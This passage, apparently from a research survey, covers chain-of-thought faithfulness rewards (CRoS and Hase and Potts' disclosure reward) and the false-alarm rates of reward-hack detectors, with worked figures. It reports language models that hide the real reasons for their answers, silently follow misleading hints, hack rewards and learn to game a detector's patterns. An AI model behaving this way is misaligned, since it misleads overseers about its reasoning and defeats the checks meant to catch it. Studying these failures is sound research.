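where $s$ is the original reasoning, $\tilde s_1$ and $\tilde s_2$ are the shuffled versions, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability. The program ranks the correct responses in each group by this score and gives the highest a bonus and the lowest a penalty. Wrong answers get neither. The cost is small, since each correct response needs only three probability calculations and no new text.

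At 1,762 tokens, the reasoning was almost as long as with the final-answer reward, and 74% of it derived the answer explicitly. The higher rate of acknowledged hints is good evidence that the reasoning was more faithful, because nothing in the reward was about hints.

However, the score depends on how a frozen model reads the text, not on what the policy did. Two agents that write the same ordered calculation get the same score, even if one of them copied the answer first. A policy could plausibly raise its score without relying on its steps any more than before, by writing steps that only make sense in order, such as "double the previous result".

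The model trained with CRoS also followed misleading hints more often. Its sycophancy score was 0.218, compared with 0.139 for the final-answer reward and 0.106 for the original model. If this score is the share of answers that follow a hint, the acknowledgement rates imply that the CRoS model silently follows a hint in about 14% of answers, compared with about 11% for the final-answer reward and 8% for the original model. The CRoS model acknowledges a larger share of the hints it follows, but it follows so many more that it also follows more of them silently.

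Penalising a model for what its visible reasoning reveals can teach it to hide the real reasons for its answers. Hase and Potts instead reward the model for disclosing them. In their method, a second model reads the first model's reasoning on a question that includes a hint, then predicts what the first model would answer without the hint. Reasoning that leads to a correct prediction becomes a positive training example, and reasoning that leads to a wrong one becomes a negative example. This penalises the model both for hiding an influence that changed its answer and for claiming one that had no effect.

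One question asked whether a woman was wrong to eat her husband's last donut, and ended with her opinion that she was not. Before training, gpt-oss-120b wrote that this was a minor matter and answered no. After training, it argued that eating the donut was wrong, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and still answered no. The answer was just as sycophantic, but a reader could now predict from the explanation what the model would have answered without her opinion.

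After training, the second model detected 87% of influential hints on the problems where it had previously detected 12%, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement carried over to kinds of hint not used in training, but hardly to hints against an answer, such as a label marking one option as incorrect. The researchers combined detection and false alarms into a score out of 100. For Qwen3-235B, this score rose from 34 to 72 on hints in favour of an answer but only from 53 to 57 on hints against one.

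Predictions for more general changes to a question improved by only about two points, and in two of the four question sets the gain came from more consistent answers rather than better reasoning. Faithfulness about planted hints may therefore be weak evidence of faithfulness in general.

The method needs at least two answers from the trained model for every example, plus predictions from the second model, and it typically lowered accuracy by one or two points. When the model rewrote its own unfaithful reasoning, training reached a score of 78 in two hours, while reinforcement learning without rewriting took more than ten. *CASE* (2026) has a similar aim, but it strengthens the link from the reasoning to the answer and weakens the direct link from the question to the answer.

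Hase and Potts trained models working alone, but their reward would also work in a discussion. B's reply would earn the reward if a reader could use it to predict correctly what B would have answered without A's argument. B could reply "I trust A on this" and be rewarded, provided that was the real reason. The reward would make B's explanations more accurate but wouldn't make B better at deciding whom to trust, so it would have to be combined with a reward for good revisions.

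### How often a flag is wrong

Even a good detector can be wrong about many of the justifications it flags. Suppose that 10% of justifications are spurious, and that a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 justifications:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not spurious | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

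Of the 125 flags, 45 (36%) are wrong. If only 2% of justifications were spurious, the same detector would produce 16 correct flags and 49 wrong ones, so 75% of its flags would be wrong.

Ren and colleagues' detector has a similar error rate. They compared it with expert labels on 300 solutions, 35.2% of which were hacks. The detector caught 61.2% of the hacks and flagged 32.4% of all solutions. That is about 21.5 correct flags and 10.9 wrong ones per 100 solutions, so about a third of the flags were wrong even though hacks were common. Ren and colleagues describe their published rates as lower bounds because the detector misses hacks. But false alarms raise the rates, and for a model that rarely uses shortcuts, they could outnumber the missed hacks.

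Random false alarms matter less when flags are used to set a reward than when they are used to accuse a particular response of giving a spurious justification. In the example, the detector flags 80% of spurious justifications and 5% of sound ones, so over many responses a penalty for flags would discourage spurious justifications, however rare they are. But if the false alarms follow a pattern, the policy will learn it. If the detector tended to flag short justifications, the policy would learn to write long ones.

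GRPO can magnify the penalty from a rare false alarm, just as it magnifies a small bonus. Suppose a group contains 16 right answers, all with sound justifications. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{16}$, or 56%. If the detector flags exactly one response, that response gets an advantage of −3.87 and the others get +0.26, however small the penalty is.

Testing the flagged responses again would remove most of the false flags. If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would flag again 64 of the 80 spurious justifications and about 2 of the 45 sound ones. About 3% of the remaining flags would then be wrong, but the two tests together would miss 36% of all spurious justifications. Two judges reading the same text are likely to share mistakes, so a better second test would be to replace the argument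 and run the turn again. This test would be run on only the 125 flagged justifications instead of all 1,000.
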